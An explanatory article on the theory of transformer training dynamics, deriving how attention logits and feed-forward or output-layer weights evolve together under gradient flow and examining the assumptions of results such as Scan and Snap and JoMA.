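# How attention and feed-forward weights evolve together during training: the theory and its assumptions

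## The transformer block and the equations that couple its two parts

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences such as text. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. It consists of a stack of similar blocks, each with two trained parts. An attention layer mixes information from different positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward layer then transforms the result at each position separately. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers in both parts, in many small steps that reduce the error of the network's predictions.

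The theory of training dynamics studies the path the weights take during training as well as where they end up. In a transformer, neither attention nor the feed-forward layer has a fixed target. What attention should select depends on what the feed-forward layer can do with it, and the feed-forward layer learns only from the mixtures that attention produces. Most of the mathematics on this coupling dates from 2023 or later, and most of it covers a single block and artificial data.

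### From tokens to a loss

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a vector, its embedding. Write x_j for the vector at position j. The attention layer multiplies x_j by three trained matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query q_j, a key k_j and a value v_j. The query at position i and the key at position j give the attention logit, a raw score:

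a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Here d is the length of the key vector. The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights:

g_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_r exp(a_ir)

For each i, the weights g_ij are positive and sum to one. The layer's output at position i is the weighted average Σ_j g_ij v_j. If all the logits are equal, attention is uniform and each of n tokens has weight 1/n. Attention entropy, −Σ_j g_ij log g_ij, measures how spread out the weights are. It equals log n for uniform attention and falls toward zero as one token's weight approaches one. Real transformers run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, but the theory mostly uses one head.

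The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), maps a vector u to W_2 φ(W_1 u), where W_1 and W_2 are trained matrices and φ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output. *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how attention and MLP weights move together, represents this connection by adding the query token's own embedding to the attention average before the MLP. Real blocks also rescale their vectors (normalization), but many of the theoretical models omit this step.

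At the top of the network a linear map turns the last vector into a prediction, and a loss L measures how wrong it is. Two losses recur in this literature: cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and squared error, ½(f − y)² for a prediction f and a target y. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the vector of derivatives of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps:

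dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Most of the theorems concern this differential equation. It is easier to analyze than the discrete steps, and the loss never increases along its solutions, because dL/dt = −‖∇L‖².

### The smallest coupled model

Suppose there is only one query, and each token i in the sequence has one attention logit a_i, one attention weight g_i and one output weight b_i, the amount it contributes to the prediction if it gets all the attention. The prediction is a single number:

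f = Σ_i g_i b_i

This is less artificial than it looks, because a one-head transformer can reduce to nearly the same form. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a one-head transformer in which a special classification token supplies the only query. The query and key matrices then affect the prediction only through one vector of logits, and the value matrix and linear output affect it only through their product, which is also a vector. Han and Ghoshdastidar train these two vectors directly. Their model also subtracts a constant from f and counts repeated tokens, which leaves the form of the derivatives unchanged.

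The derivative with respect to an output weight is immediate, since f is linear in b:

df/db_i = g_i

For the logits, the softmax has to come in. Raising a_i raises g_i and lowers every other attention weight, because the weights must still sum to one. In symbols, dg_i/da_i = g_i(1 − g_i), and dg_j/da_i = −g_j g_i for every other token j. Multiplying each change by the matching b and adding up gives g_i b_i − g_i Σ_j g_j b_j. The sum in the last term is f itself, so

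df/da_i = g_i (b_i − f)

A token's logit therefore matters to the extent that its output weight differs from the current average. With squared error, gradient flow on a single example becomes

db_i/dt = (y − f) g_i

da_i/dt = (y − f) g_i (b_i − f)

Each equation contains the other layer's weights. Attention scales the output layer's gradient, so the output weight of a token with an attention weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as fast as it would under full attention. If all the b_i are equal, f equals their common value whatever the attention weights are, so every attention logit has a gradient of exactly zero.

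With three tokens, uniform attention and b = (0.3, 0, 0), the prediction is f = 0.1. The derivative of f with respect to the first logit is ⅓ × (0.3 − 0.1), about 0.067, and with respect to each of the other two is ⅓ × (0 − 0.1), about −0.033. These derivatives sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. If the target is 1, the error y − f is 0.9, so the logits move at rates 0.06, −0.03 and −0.03 while each output weight rises at 0.3. If the target is 0, the error is negative and attention moves away from the first token.

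If attention concentrates to g = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) with the same b, the prediction is 0.294 and the derivative for the first logit shrinks to about 0.006, less than a tenth of its earlier value. The attention gradient approaches zero when the output weights are nearly equal or when attention is concentrated on one token.

In the example, the entries of b were unequal from the start. Training on one sequence cannot make equal output weights unequal, because under uniform attention all three rise at the same rate. The inequality has to come from a second sequence with different tokens. For example, a model could start with every logit and output weight at zero and train on tokens 1, 2 and 3 with target 1 and on tokens 2 and 3 alone with target −1. In one gradient step with η = 1 on the summed loss, the first sequence raises all three output weights by ⅓ and the second lowers the weights of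 tokens 2 and 3 by ½, which gives b = (⅓, −⅙, −⅙). The first sequence produces an attention gradient only after this step, and that gradient favours token 1. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove, for one task of this kind, that a single attention step taken before any training of the output layer is not enough.

Snell, Zhong and colleagues noticed the pattern before the transformer theory existed, in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021). They studied attention on top of LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, mostly for translation. They argued that the network first learns which input word goes with which output word, from co-occurrence under nearly uniform attention, and that this knowledge then drives attention. To test this, they removed the co-occurrence signal by having the network copy sequences that all contained the same 40 words in different orders. Some of the 20 training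 runs failed, but every run succeeded when they drew the 40 words from a pool of 60 instead. Since some runs succeeded even without the signal, a network can escape the equal-weights trap when it has random starting weights and a recurrent memory, which keep the symmetry from ever being exact.

### The same gradient with vectors

In a real attention layer the values are vectors and many queries share them. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the general formulas for one head. Let u_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention output at position i, so that −u_i is the direction in which that output should move. Then

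∂L/∂a_ij = g_ij (u_i · v_j − Σ_r g_ir u_i · v_r)

∂L/∂v_j = Σ_i g_ij u_i

Here u_i · v_j, the effect of value j on the loss at position i, replaces the scalar b_i, and it is again compared with a weighted average. Since u points towards higher loss, gradient descent raises the logits of tokens whose u_i · v_j is below that average. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the same result in reinforcement learning terms, where the logit gradient depends on the difference between the benefit of more weight on one token and the expected benefit under the current attention.

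Agarwal and colleagues read the two formulas as a feedback loop. When a value helps a query, the query attends to it more. The query then has more influence on how the value changes, which makes the value more useful to the query and increases the attention again. They compare this to expectation–maximization, a classical algorithm that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving the cluster centres, but they offer the comparison as an interpretation and don't prove any guarantees from it. The formulas give the direction of the next step. Predicting the result of thousands of steps requires solving the equations, which is much harder for the full block.

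### Why the full system is hard

The minimal model has two sets of unknowns. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, keep four matrices: the embeddings W_0, the output projection W_1, and W_Q and W_K. The token-to-token logits form a table Φ = W_0 W_Q W_Kᵀ W_0ᵀ, and gradient flow for the query matrix alone is

dW_Q/dt = −W_0ᵀ (∂L/∂Φ) W_0 W_K

So how fast W_Q changes depends on the current embeddings, the keys, and ∂L/∂Φ, which itself depends on everything in the model, including the product M = W_0 W_1 that produces the predictions. In the limit of many samples and long sequences, ∂L/∂Φ contains M as a factor. When all four matrices are zero, M is zero and so is the attention gradient. This is the matrix form of the equal-b case.

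Even in one dimension, a logit moves differently when it is a product of trained parameters. Suppose a single logit is a = qk, with q and k both trained, and write r for −dL/da. Gradient flow gives dq/dt = kr and dk/dt = qr, so the logit moves at rate (q² + k²)r. If a were a free parameter, it would move at rate r. When q and k start small, the logit therefore moves slowly at first and then accelerates, which does not happen in a model with free logits. The equations also show that q² − k² stays constant. A function of the weights that keeps its initial value throughout gradient flow is called a conservation law, or invariant, and some can be used to eliminate an unknown. The conservation is exact only for gradient flow, since a gradient step of size η multiplies q² − k² by 1 − η²r².

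The softmax adds another coupling, because each attention weight depends on all the logits in the sequence, and the training loss averages over many sequences with different tokens. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also train four matrices together in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*. They say the analysis is difficult because the matrices influence one another and because it is hard to track how each one's row and column spaces change. They instead track the matrices' effects on particular tokens, which still leaves six kinds of interacting variables.

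### What "MLP" and "joint" mean in these papers

Papers use "MLP" and "feed-forward layer" to mean different things, which matters when comparing their theorems. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's work, the feed-forward layer is a linear output layer, the vector b of the minimal model. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which preceded *JoMA* and has the same first authors, calls the corresponding linear part a decoder.

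Yang and colleagues use a "linear MLP" with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. Only the lower layer is trained; the upper layer is a fixed vector of random signs, +1 or −1. Together the layers still form a linear map, so each token's contribution is again a single number like b_i, but this number comes from a product of trained matrices and changes differently during training.

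*JoMA* includes a nonlinearity φ, but its equations describe only how the lower matrix W_1 changes. Because of the nonlinearity, the derivative φ′ enters the gradient, so which inputs train a given hidden unit depends on that unit's current weights. The theory least often covers the full nonlinear MLP of an actual transformer, which has W_1, φ and W_2 and trains both matrices.

"Joint training" means that attention and feed-forward (or output) weights both change at every step, though other parts of the network may stay fixed. Yang and colleagues, for example, update their four matrices simultaneously from random initial values but keep the top vector fixed. The joint dynamics in *JoMA* link the attention logits to the lower MLP matrix, assuming that certain averages of the gradient arriving from the layers above stay constant.

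Staged training updates one set of weights while the other is frozen, and the two may then switch roles. Han and Ghoshdastidar analyse a schedule with one step on the output layer, one on attention, and then further output steps until the loss is small. Each stage is far simpler than the coupled problem, but staging loses some of the behaviour of joint training. In their joint runs, the output weight of the important token can overshoot and come back down while attention concentrates. Freezing the output layer during the attention step removes this effect.

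Timescale separation is an intermediate approach. Both layers train, but the analysis assumes that one learns so much faster that the other can be treated as constant. *Scan and Snap* gives the decoder a much larger learning rate than attention. It first solves for the decoder with attention held fixed, then substitutes the solution into the attention equation.

### Common simplifications

Several other assumptions recur, often in combination:

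- Merged parameterization: the product of the query and key matrices, or the table of logits itself, counts as one free parameter.
- Orthonormal embeddings: token vectors have length one and stand at right angles to each other, so tokens do not interfere.
- Frozen attention: the attention weights stay at fixed values, as when Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, hold them uniform and train only the embeddings.
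- Linear attention: the logits themselves replace the softmax weights.
- Exponential attention: the exponential remains, but a constant replaces the softmax's denominator.
- No positional encoding: apart from the choice of query token, the order of the tokens has no effect.
- Infinitely long sequences: the share of each token in a sequence equals its probability.
- Population loss: the loss is an average over the whole data distribution instead of a finite training set.
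- Special initialization: training starts from a convenient point, often with all weights at zero.
- Lazy regime: weights stay close to their initial values, and the network behaves almost like a linear model in its weights.
- Mean-field limit: a distribution of weights describes a very large network in place of the individual weights, as in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026), which also sets the key matrix to the identity.

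## Treating the output layer as much faster than attention

Physicists and mathematicians have long used timescale separation for systems that combine a fast variable with a slow one, and Borkar analysed iterative algorithms of this type in 1997. Marion and Berthier (2023), in *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks*, applied it to networks with one hidden layer. Write u for the inner weights and a for the outer weights, and let the inner learning rate be a small fraction ε of the outer one:

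da/dt = −∇_a L

du/dt = −ε ∇_u L

For fixed u the loss is convex in a, so a reaches its best value a*(u) before u has moved noticeably. In the limit ε → 0, with time rescaled to τ = εt, the system becomes

a = a*(u), du/dτ = −∇_u L(a*(u), u)

This leaves a single unknown, u. The dependence of a* on u adds no extra term, because ∇_a L is zero at a*(u). Marion and Berthier use the reduction to prove that, with high probability, a network with finitely many hidden units can learn any piecewise constant function of one variable to any accuracy if ε is small enough and the nonlinearity is sharp enough. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few examples, reached the optimum when ε was small but could fail when it was not.

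This approach fails for attention if the output layer can fit the data under any attention pattern, because the error at a*(u) is then zero and attention receives no gradient. *Scan and Snap* avoids this because it uses cross-entropy, whose minimum lies at infinite weights, so the output layer keeps improving but never reaches the minimum. Tian and colleagues therefore substitute the output layer's solution as a function of time, and attention learns from the remaining error.

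### One layer and two matrices

The model in *Scan and Snap* has one attention head and a linear decoder. Let M be the size of the vocabulary and U the matrix of embeddings, with one row per token. Tian and colleagues merge the trained matrices into two tables of token pairs:

Z = U W_Q W_Kᵀ Uᵀ / √d

Y = U W_Vᵀ Uᵀ

The entry Z_ml is the attention logit from query token m to token l, and Y_lj is what token l contributes to the score of j as the next token. This merged parameterization is used only to make the analysis easier, since each table would have about 2.5 billion entries with the 50,272-token vocabulary of the language model OPT. The query does not attend to itself, and the model rescales the attention average to length one before passing it to the decoder.

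The data consist of K sequence classes, one for each possible next token n. A sequence of class n ends with a query token m, and the task is to predict n. The generator draws every earlier token l independently with probability P(l|n). A token is *distinct* if it can occur in only one class and *common* if it can occur in several.

*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) uses the same construction and illustrates it with sentences like "cat sat on the mat" and "dog sat on the rug". The query is the "the" before the last word, and the next token is "mat" or "rug". "Cat" and "dog" are distinct tokens, while "sat" and "on" are common tokens that don't help with the prediction.

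In a very long sequence, the total attention on token l is proportional to P(l|n) exp(z_l), where z_l is the token's logit for the current query. When all logits are zero, each token gets attention in proportion to its frequency. The vector f_n contains the attention shares in class n, rescaled to length one.

### The assumptions

| Assumption | Form in *Scan and Snap* | Use in the proofs |
|---|---|---|
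| No positional encoding | Token order has no effect | A sequence reduces to its token counts |
| Infinitely long sequences | T → ∞ | Token counts match the class probabilities |
| Fast decoder | η_Y ≫ η_Z | Attention stays constant while Y learns |
| Weakly correlated classes | M ≫ K², with small but nonzero overlaps between the f_n | Classes interfere little |
| Next token determines the query | m = ψ(n) | The label n alone identifies a class |
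| Zero initialization | Y = Z = 0 | Attention follows frequency at first, and predictions are uniform |
| Balanced sampling | One sequence per step, all classes equally likely | Each class receives about t/K of t updates, for t ≫ K² |
| Restricted sizes | M ≫ 100 and M^(−0.99) ≪ η_Y < 1 | A continuous solution can replace the discrete steps |
| Altered decoder gradient | An update that affects only the current class | The decoder equation has an explicit solution |

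Several next tokens can share a query, and the task is interesting only if some do, because otherwise the query alone would determine the next token.

The condition on correlations is stricter than its name suggests. It applies to a matrix E that contains the overlaps f_n · f_n′ between different classes, with zeros on the diagonal. Every eigenvalue of E must have an absolute value of at least 6/√M, and the largest must stay below 1/K. Both bounds can hold only if M exceeds 36K², so ten classes need a vocabulary of more than 3,600 tokens. The lower bound is also hard to maintain because training reduces attention to common tokens, which reduces the overlap between classes.

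### The decoder solution and its altered gradient

With attention fixed, a sequence of class n changes Y by η_Y f_n (e_n − α_n)ᵀ per unit of time. Here e_n has a one for the correct next token and zeros elsewhere, and α_n holds the predicted probabilities. The scores that the decoder gives to sequences of class j are w_j = Yᵀ f_j, so they move as

dw_j/dt = η_Y (f_j · f_n)(e_n − α_n)

A sequence of one class therefore changes the scores in every class that overlaps with it, which leaves K coupled equations. Tian and colleagues decouple them by replacing f_n in the update with a direction whose inner product is one with f_n and zero with every other class vector. Then only w_n changes, and each class has its own equation.

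This is no longer the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The change appears in Lemma 3, not among the numbered assumptions, but the later theorems depend on it. The change is small when the overlaps are small. Tian and colleagues also argue that if all overlaps equal c, the true gradient gives the same solution with a lower learning rate, (1 − c)η_Y. That argument supports the approximation informally but doesn't prove it harmless, because it relies on a sum over the next tokens that vanishes only when K = M, whereas the theorem requires M ≫ K².

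The decoupled equation has a neat solution. All M − 1 wrong tokens have equal scores by symmetry, so a single number matters: the gap G between the correct token's score and the others. After s updates on a class,

e^G + (M − 1)G = Mη_Y s + 1

The probability of the correct token is p = e^G / (M − 1 + e^G). While G is small, the second term on the left dominates, and G grows in proportion to s. Later, the exponential dominates, and G grows only as ln(Mη_Y s).

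Attention learns at a speed proportional to a factor γ. For a large vocabulary it is close to

γ ≈ G(1 − p)

Each part of this product has a plain meaning. At the start G is zero, so attention has no gradient, just as in the minimal model with equal output weights. Late in training 1 − p approaches zero because little error remains. Solving the equation for K = 10, M = 1,000 and η_Y = 0.5 gives:

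| Step t | Score gap G | Probability of correct token | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 113 | 5.4 | 0.19 | 4.4 |
| 276 | 8.6 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| 365 | 9.1 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 0.98 | 0.3 |

The factor peaks near step 113, when the decoder gives the correct token a probability of less than one fifth. So the strongest signal for attention arrives while the decoder is still learning. But the proof holds attention fixed when it solves for Y, then lets attention change over the same steps. The two calculations agree only if η_Z is small enough that attention barely changes during this period.

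### Which tokens gain attention

Substituting the decoder solution into the attention gradient gives, for a token l and a query m,

dz_l/dt = η_Z γ Σ_n f_nl Σ_n′ β_nn′ [(f_n · f_n′) f_nl − f_n′l]

The outer sum runs over the classes with query m and the inner sum over all other classes. The coefficient β_nn′ is approximately the overlap between the two classes. A distinct token does not occur in the other classes, so f_n′l is zero and the equation reduces to

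dz_l/dt = η_Z ξ_n f_nl²

where ξ_n = γ Σ_n′ β_nn′ (f_n · f_n′). Tian and colleagues prove that ξ_n is positive, so the logit of every distinct token rises.

For a common token, the subtracted term f_n′l matters. If the vocabulary contains exactly one common token, and at least one class with the query also has a distinct token, this term is large enough to lower the common token's logit. The logit falls because the common token is the only source of overlap between classes, and moving attention away from it makes them easier to tell apart.

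With several common tokens, it is harder to determine whether each one gains or loses attention. Tian and colleagues prove that all of them lose attention in a symmetric case, where every class has the same query, each common token is equally frequent in all classes, and the distinct tokens of any two classes have matching probabilities. They do not prove the general claim that attention drops common tokens. They also point out that in a small dataset, a common token may happen to appear in only one class, and attention to it then rises as if it were distinct.

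Distinct tokens of the same class also compete with each other. Each logit rises at a rate proportional to the square of the token's current attention, so a token that starts ahead pulls further ahead. For two such tokens l and l′, write s_l = P(l|n) exp(z_l) for the attention score before normalization. The equation above implies that 1/s_l² and 1/s_l′² fall at the same rate. Their difference therefore stays constant, which makes it a conservation law. Define the relative gain r = (s_l/s_l′)² − 1. With logits that start at zero, the conservation law gives

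r(t) = r(0) exp(2z_l(t))

Suppose the two tokens have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. Their attention ratio starts at 2, so r(0) = 2² − 1 = 3. When the leading token's logit reaches 1, r = 3e² ≈ 22.2, and the attention ratio is √23.2 ≈ 4.8. By then the weaker token's logit has risen to only about 0.12; if it had stayed at zero, the ratio would have been 2e ≈ 5.4. Against a token with probability 0.1, the leading token's attention ratio grows from 4 to about 10.6 over the same period.

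The "scan" in the title refers to this movement of attention away from rarer distinct tokens and towards the one that occurs most often with the query. Every distinct token identifies its class perfectly, so the preference comes only from frequency.

Tokens with equal probabilities and equal initial logits keep equal logits throughout training. In a real network, random initialization makes the logits differ from the start. Tian and colleagues suggest this as one reason for using several attention heads, since heads with different initial logits can end up attending to different combinations of tokens.

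### When attention slows down

How far the leading token gets depends on how quickly ξ_n decays. To estimate that rate, Tian and colleagues approximate further by assuming a single common token and a single query for all classes, treating the length of each attention vector before rescaling as a constant ρ, and taking the common token's share to be small. The slowdown theorem solves the resulting approximate equations exactly.

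In that model the common token's logit z_c follows

dz_c/dt = −(η_Z K/ρ⁴) γ e^(4z_c)

Because the decoder solution gives γ explicitly, this equation can be integrated. For large M the result is

e^(−4z_c) = 1 + A G²

with A = 2K²η_Z/(η_Y ρ⁴). The leading distinct token's logit rises by at most as much as the common token's falls. Its growth factor exp(2z), the quantity that multiplies r(0), is therefore at most √(1 + A G²). Once A G² is large, this bound is proportional to the decoder's score gap G.

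Attention thus inherits the two phases of the decoder. Up to t = K ln M/η_Y, G grows linearly with time, and so does the bound on the growth factor. After about

t₀ = 2K ln M/η_Y

it grows only logarithmically. With K = 10, M = 1,000 and η_Y = 0.5, t₀ is 2 × 10 × 6.91/0.5, or about 276 steps. The exact statement multiplies this by 1 + δ′, where δ′ is of order ln ln M/ln M. For M = 1,000 the correction is not negligible, and it moves the threshold to about 365 steps.

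Tian and colleagues call the change a phase transition, and the near-freezing of attention after it the "snap". However, the solution for G bends smoothly, and attention never stops changing. In the example, G rises from 10.6 at step 1,000 to 13.1 at step 10,000, so ten times as much training increases the bound on the growth factor by about a quarter. Since the growth factor still goes to infinity, the most frequent distinct token would eventually take nearly all the attention from the other distinct tokens in its class, though not in any realistic amount of time. In the abstract they submitted to the NeurIPS conference, Tian and colleagues described the process as stopping. In a later version, they wrote that it "decelerates", which is closer to the theorem.

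According to the formulas, the learning rates also affect the final attention pattern. A larger η_Y makes the slowdown happen earlier and, through A, leaves attention more widely spread. Raising both rates together narrows attention late in training. So the better the fast-decoder assumption holds, the less attention has concentrated by the time the decoder reaches a given accuracy.

### Experiments with SGD and Adam

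Tian and colleagues plotted the theoretical growth factor for the example above with η_Z = 0.5 and η_Y set to 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Smaller values of η_Y gave a later transition and a larger growth factor, as the formulas imply. The plot illustrates the equations but does not test their assumptions, some of which fail here. The 276-step case has η_Y = η_Z, so the decoder is no faster than attention, and 1,000 tokens are too few to satisfy the condition on correlations.

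The first training experiment, Syn-Small, has two classes and 30 tokens. Ten tokens are common to both classes, and each class has ten distinct tokens whose probabilities increase from the first to the last. The model started from zero and trained with SGD and momentum on sequences of 128 tokens. With both learning rates, η_Y and η_Z, set to 1, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens of each class. Raising η_Y alone to 10 made training converge faster and left the final attention more spread out. Both results match the predictions even though the setup has ten common tokens and a small vocabulary.

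Syn-Medium extends this to as many as 10 query tokens and 20 next tokens. Here Tian and colleagues measured the attention entropy over distinct tokens, averaged over ten random seeds. Entropy fell as η_Z increased. At fixed η_Z it rose with η_Y, but only once η_Y/η_Z passed a threshold of about 2. They attribute the threshold to the assumption that the decoder is fast, which doesn't hold at lower ratios. The changes were moderate, with average entropy ranging from roughly 1.4 to 2.0 in the smallest setting and from about 1.8 to 2.05 in the largest.

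For natural text, Tian and colleagues used SGD to train one-layer and three-layer models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These models had ordinary embeddings and weight matrices instead of free tables Y and Z. Attention in the lowest layer became concentrated and then nearly froze, although the learning rate stayed constant. In one-layer models, higher learning rates led to lower entropy. These results roughly match the theory, but all weights shared one learning rate, so the experiment barely tests timescale separation. They note that it is unclear how to set η_Y and η_Z separately in the ordinary parameterization.

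The theory applies least well to Adam, the optimizer that most transformer training uses, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. On Syn-Small with Adam, equal learning rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 made attention settle on different subsets of the distinct tokens. The growth law requires each logit to move in proportion to the square of the token's attention, and Adam's rescaling breaks that proportion. Tian and colleagues leave the analysis of Adam open, and in *JoMA* they also list the missing residual connection, the missing MLP nonlinearity and the lack of joint training as limitations of *Scan and Snap*.

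### Varying the ratio instead of assuming it

Vashisht and Ramaswamy keep the distinction between common and distinct tokens but vary the relative speed of the two layers. Their synthetic task has four classes, each with ten distinct tokens, plus ten common tokens. They trained every model to nearly zero loss and then measured how much attention went to distinct tokens, which varied widely between models. When the output weights (W_O W_V) and the query-key weights were each a product of two trained matrices, many predictions were correct with little attention on distinct tokens. Raising the query-key learning rate shifted attention towards those tokens without reducing accuracy.

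To find out why, they held the total attention on distinct tokens at a fixed level and trained only the output weights. With the product W_O W_V, the loss came close to zero with just 20% of attention on distinct tokens, and beyond 40% sharper attention reduced it little further. With a single merged output matrix, the loss fell more slowly, so sharper attention could still reduce it over a wider range. An output layer that removes the error quickly also removes the gradient for attention, which is the same mechanism that causes the snap.

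The tables Y and Z in *Scan and Snap* are merged parameters, whereas an ordinary transformer trains the factors separately. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove that, from a balanced start with W_Oᵀ W_O = W_V W_Vᵀ, the product W_O W_V follows the merged gradient multiplied by a factor that grows with the product. Training two factors therefore resembles training one matrix with a learning rate that increases over time, as with the logit a = qk in one dimension. Equal learning rates in the code can produce different speeds in the merged parameters, and the ratio η_Y/η_Z has no fixed counterpart in an ordinary transformer.

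For orthogonal, symmetric data, Vashisht and Ramaswamy find that the output weights grow like log t and the query-key weights like log² t, with constants that depend on the ratio of learning rates. In *Scan and Snap*, the leading attention logit grows only like ln ln t. Part of the difference may come from the rescaling of the attention output, which Vashisht and Ramaswamy leave out. In both analyses, relatively faster query-key learning gives sharper attention. Vashisht and Ramaswamy also observed this on language datasets where annotators had marked the relevant words.

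It is less certain whether the output layer learns clearly faster than attention in ordinary training. Li, Li and Risteski used a two-stage approximation in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, but found that the stages depend on the initialization and learning rate and are usually not visible with common default settings. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's joint runs, the output weight of the important token pulls ahead of the others before its attention logit does, but an analysis that assumes a fast decoder cannot show whether that order is necessary.

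## An exact relation between attention logits and feed-forward weights

*Scan and Snap* removes one of its two unknowns by assuming that the output layer learns much faster than attention. *JoMA* (Tian et al., ICLR 2024) does not need that assumption. It shows that, under certain conditions, the attention logits are a fixed function of the lower MLP weights throughout training, so the MLP weights are the only unknowns left.

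The idea already works in the minimal model. Replace the softmax with plain exponentials, so that f = Σ_i exp(a_i) b_i. With squared error on one example, gradient flow gives

db_i/dt = (y − f) exp(a_i)

da_i/dt = (y − f) exp(a_i) b_i

The two right-hand sides differ only by the factor b_i. Therefore da_i/dt = b_i db_i/dt, which is the derivative of ½b_i², so a_i − ½b_i² keeps its initial value. The error y − f cancels, so this holds for any target, however the error changes during training.

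### The derivation for exponential attention

*JoMA* extends this to an MLP with many hidden units (neurons) and any nonlinearity φ. Let e_l be the embedding of context token l and e_q the embedding of the query token. If token l makes up a share n_l of the sequence and has logit z_l, its attention score is

s_l = n_l exp(z_l)/A

where A is a constant. The MLP receives the vector u = Σ_l s_l e_l + e_q, whose last term is the residual connection. Neuron k has a weight vector w_k and outputs h_k = φ(w_k · u). Write v_kl = w_k · e_l for the weight that neuron k gives to token l.

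Let δ_k be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's input w_k · u. It includes φ′ and the gradient backpropagated from the layers above. Let E be the average over a batch in which every sequence has the same query. The derivation by Tian and colleagues takes five steps.

1. Gradient flow for the lower MLP weights is dw_k/dt = E[δ_k u].
2. Taking the inner product with e_l gives dv_kl/dt = E[δ_k s_l], because e_l is at right angles to every other embedding in u, including the query's.
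3. Raising z_l changes only s_l, and it changes s_l at rate s_l. The input of neuron k therefore changes at rate v_kl s_l, and summing over neurons gives dz_l/dt = E[Σ_k δ_k v_kl s_l].
4. The weight v_kl is the same for every sequence, so it can move outside the average: dz_l/dt = Σ_k v_kl E[δ_k s_l] = Σ_k v_kl dv_kl/dt.
5. The last expression is the derivative of half the sum of squares, so

z_l(t) = ½ Σ_k v_kl(t)² + c_l

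The constant c_l equals z_l(0) − ½ Σ_k v_kl(0)², which is zero if all weights start at zero.

The formula squares the weights, so their signs make no difference. If one neuron gives a token weight 1 and another gives it weight −1, the token's logit is 1 and its score is e ≈ 2.7 times the initial score. A token that the MLP uses as evidence against an answer gets as much attention as one that it uses as evidence for it. When all weights start at zero, no logit can become negative, so exponential attention can reduce a token's share of attention only by raising the logits of other tokens.

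### What the identity requires

The five steps do not use the main assumption in *JoMA*, stationary gradients, under which averages of the gradient from the layers above stay constant. Because δ_k can change in any way, the identity holds for any φ and any loss, even while the layers above are training. Tian and colleagues need stationarity only later, to solve for the weights themselves.

The derivation uses five other conditions: merged logits, equal learning rates, orthonormal embeddings, a constant normalization and a single query per batch. For each condition, a short calculation shows what happens without it.

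*Merged logits.* Each z_l has to be a free parameter. Suppose instead that a single logit is a product a = qk of two trained numbers, and write S for half the sum of squared MLP weights. As in the one-dimensional example earlier, the logit then moves (q² + k²) times as fast as a free one, so da/dt = (q² + k²) dS/dt. If q and k start equal, they stay equal, q² + k² is 2a, and the solution is

a(t) = a(0) exp(2S(t) − 2S(0))

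The MLP weights still determine the logit, but the relation is exponential. With a(0) = 0.01, the logit rises only to 0.07 when S increases by 1, and to 4.0 when S increases by 3. A free logit would have risen by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second. With full query and key matrices, many logits share the same parameters, so no formula this simple is available.

The factor ½ applies when attention and the MLP have equal learning rates. If their learning rates are η_z and η_v respectively, the factor becomes η_z/(2η_v) and the rest of the relation is unchanged.

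The derivation assumes that the embeddings are orthonormal. If they overlap, step 2 gives dv_kl/dt = Σ_j (e_l · e_j) E[δ_k s_j] plus a term from the query, so a token's MLP weight also responds to attention on other tokens. Tian and colleagues point out that M vectors can have inner products of at most ε in about 8ε⁻² ln M dimensions. For 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, that bound gives about 8,700 dimensions. They leave the error terms from these nonzero inner products to future work. The embeddings and the value matrix, which the model absorbs into them, must also stay fixed during training.

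*Constant normalization.* The denominator A may differ between sequences, but it cannot depend on the logits. The softmax denominator does.

*A single query per batch.* The MLP weights are common to all queries, whereas each query m has its own logits z_ml. If query m has probability P(m), then dv_kl/dt is a sum over queries with terms P(m) E_m[δ_k s_l], while z_ml receives only its own term, P(m) Σ_k v_kl E_m[δ_k s_l]. Adding up the logit equations recovers the whole:

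Σ_m z_ml(t) = ½ Σ_k v_kl(t)² + c_l

With mixed queries, the MLP weights thus determine only the sum of a token's logits over all queries. If the logits for two queries sum to 0.5, they could be 0.5 and 0, or 2 and −1.5. Alternating between single-query batches has the same effect, because z_ml changes only during the batches for query m, while v_kl changes during all of them. This is a serious restriction for language, where a word can be important after one query and irrelevant after another.

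### Linear and softmax attention

For linear attention, s_l = n_l z_l, so the derivative of s_l is s_l/z_l instead of s_l. The same steps give z_l dz_l/dt = Σ_k v_kl dv_kl/dt, and hence

z_l(t)² = Σ_k v_kl(t)² + c_l

This is the matrix version of the constant q² − k². The constant c_l is again zero when all weights start at zero, but linear attention never learns from that starting point. Every score is zero, so the v_kl don't change, and as long as the v_kl are zero, the logits don't change either.

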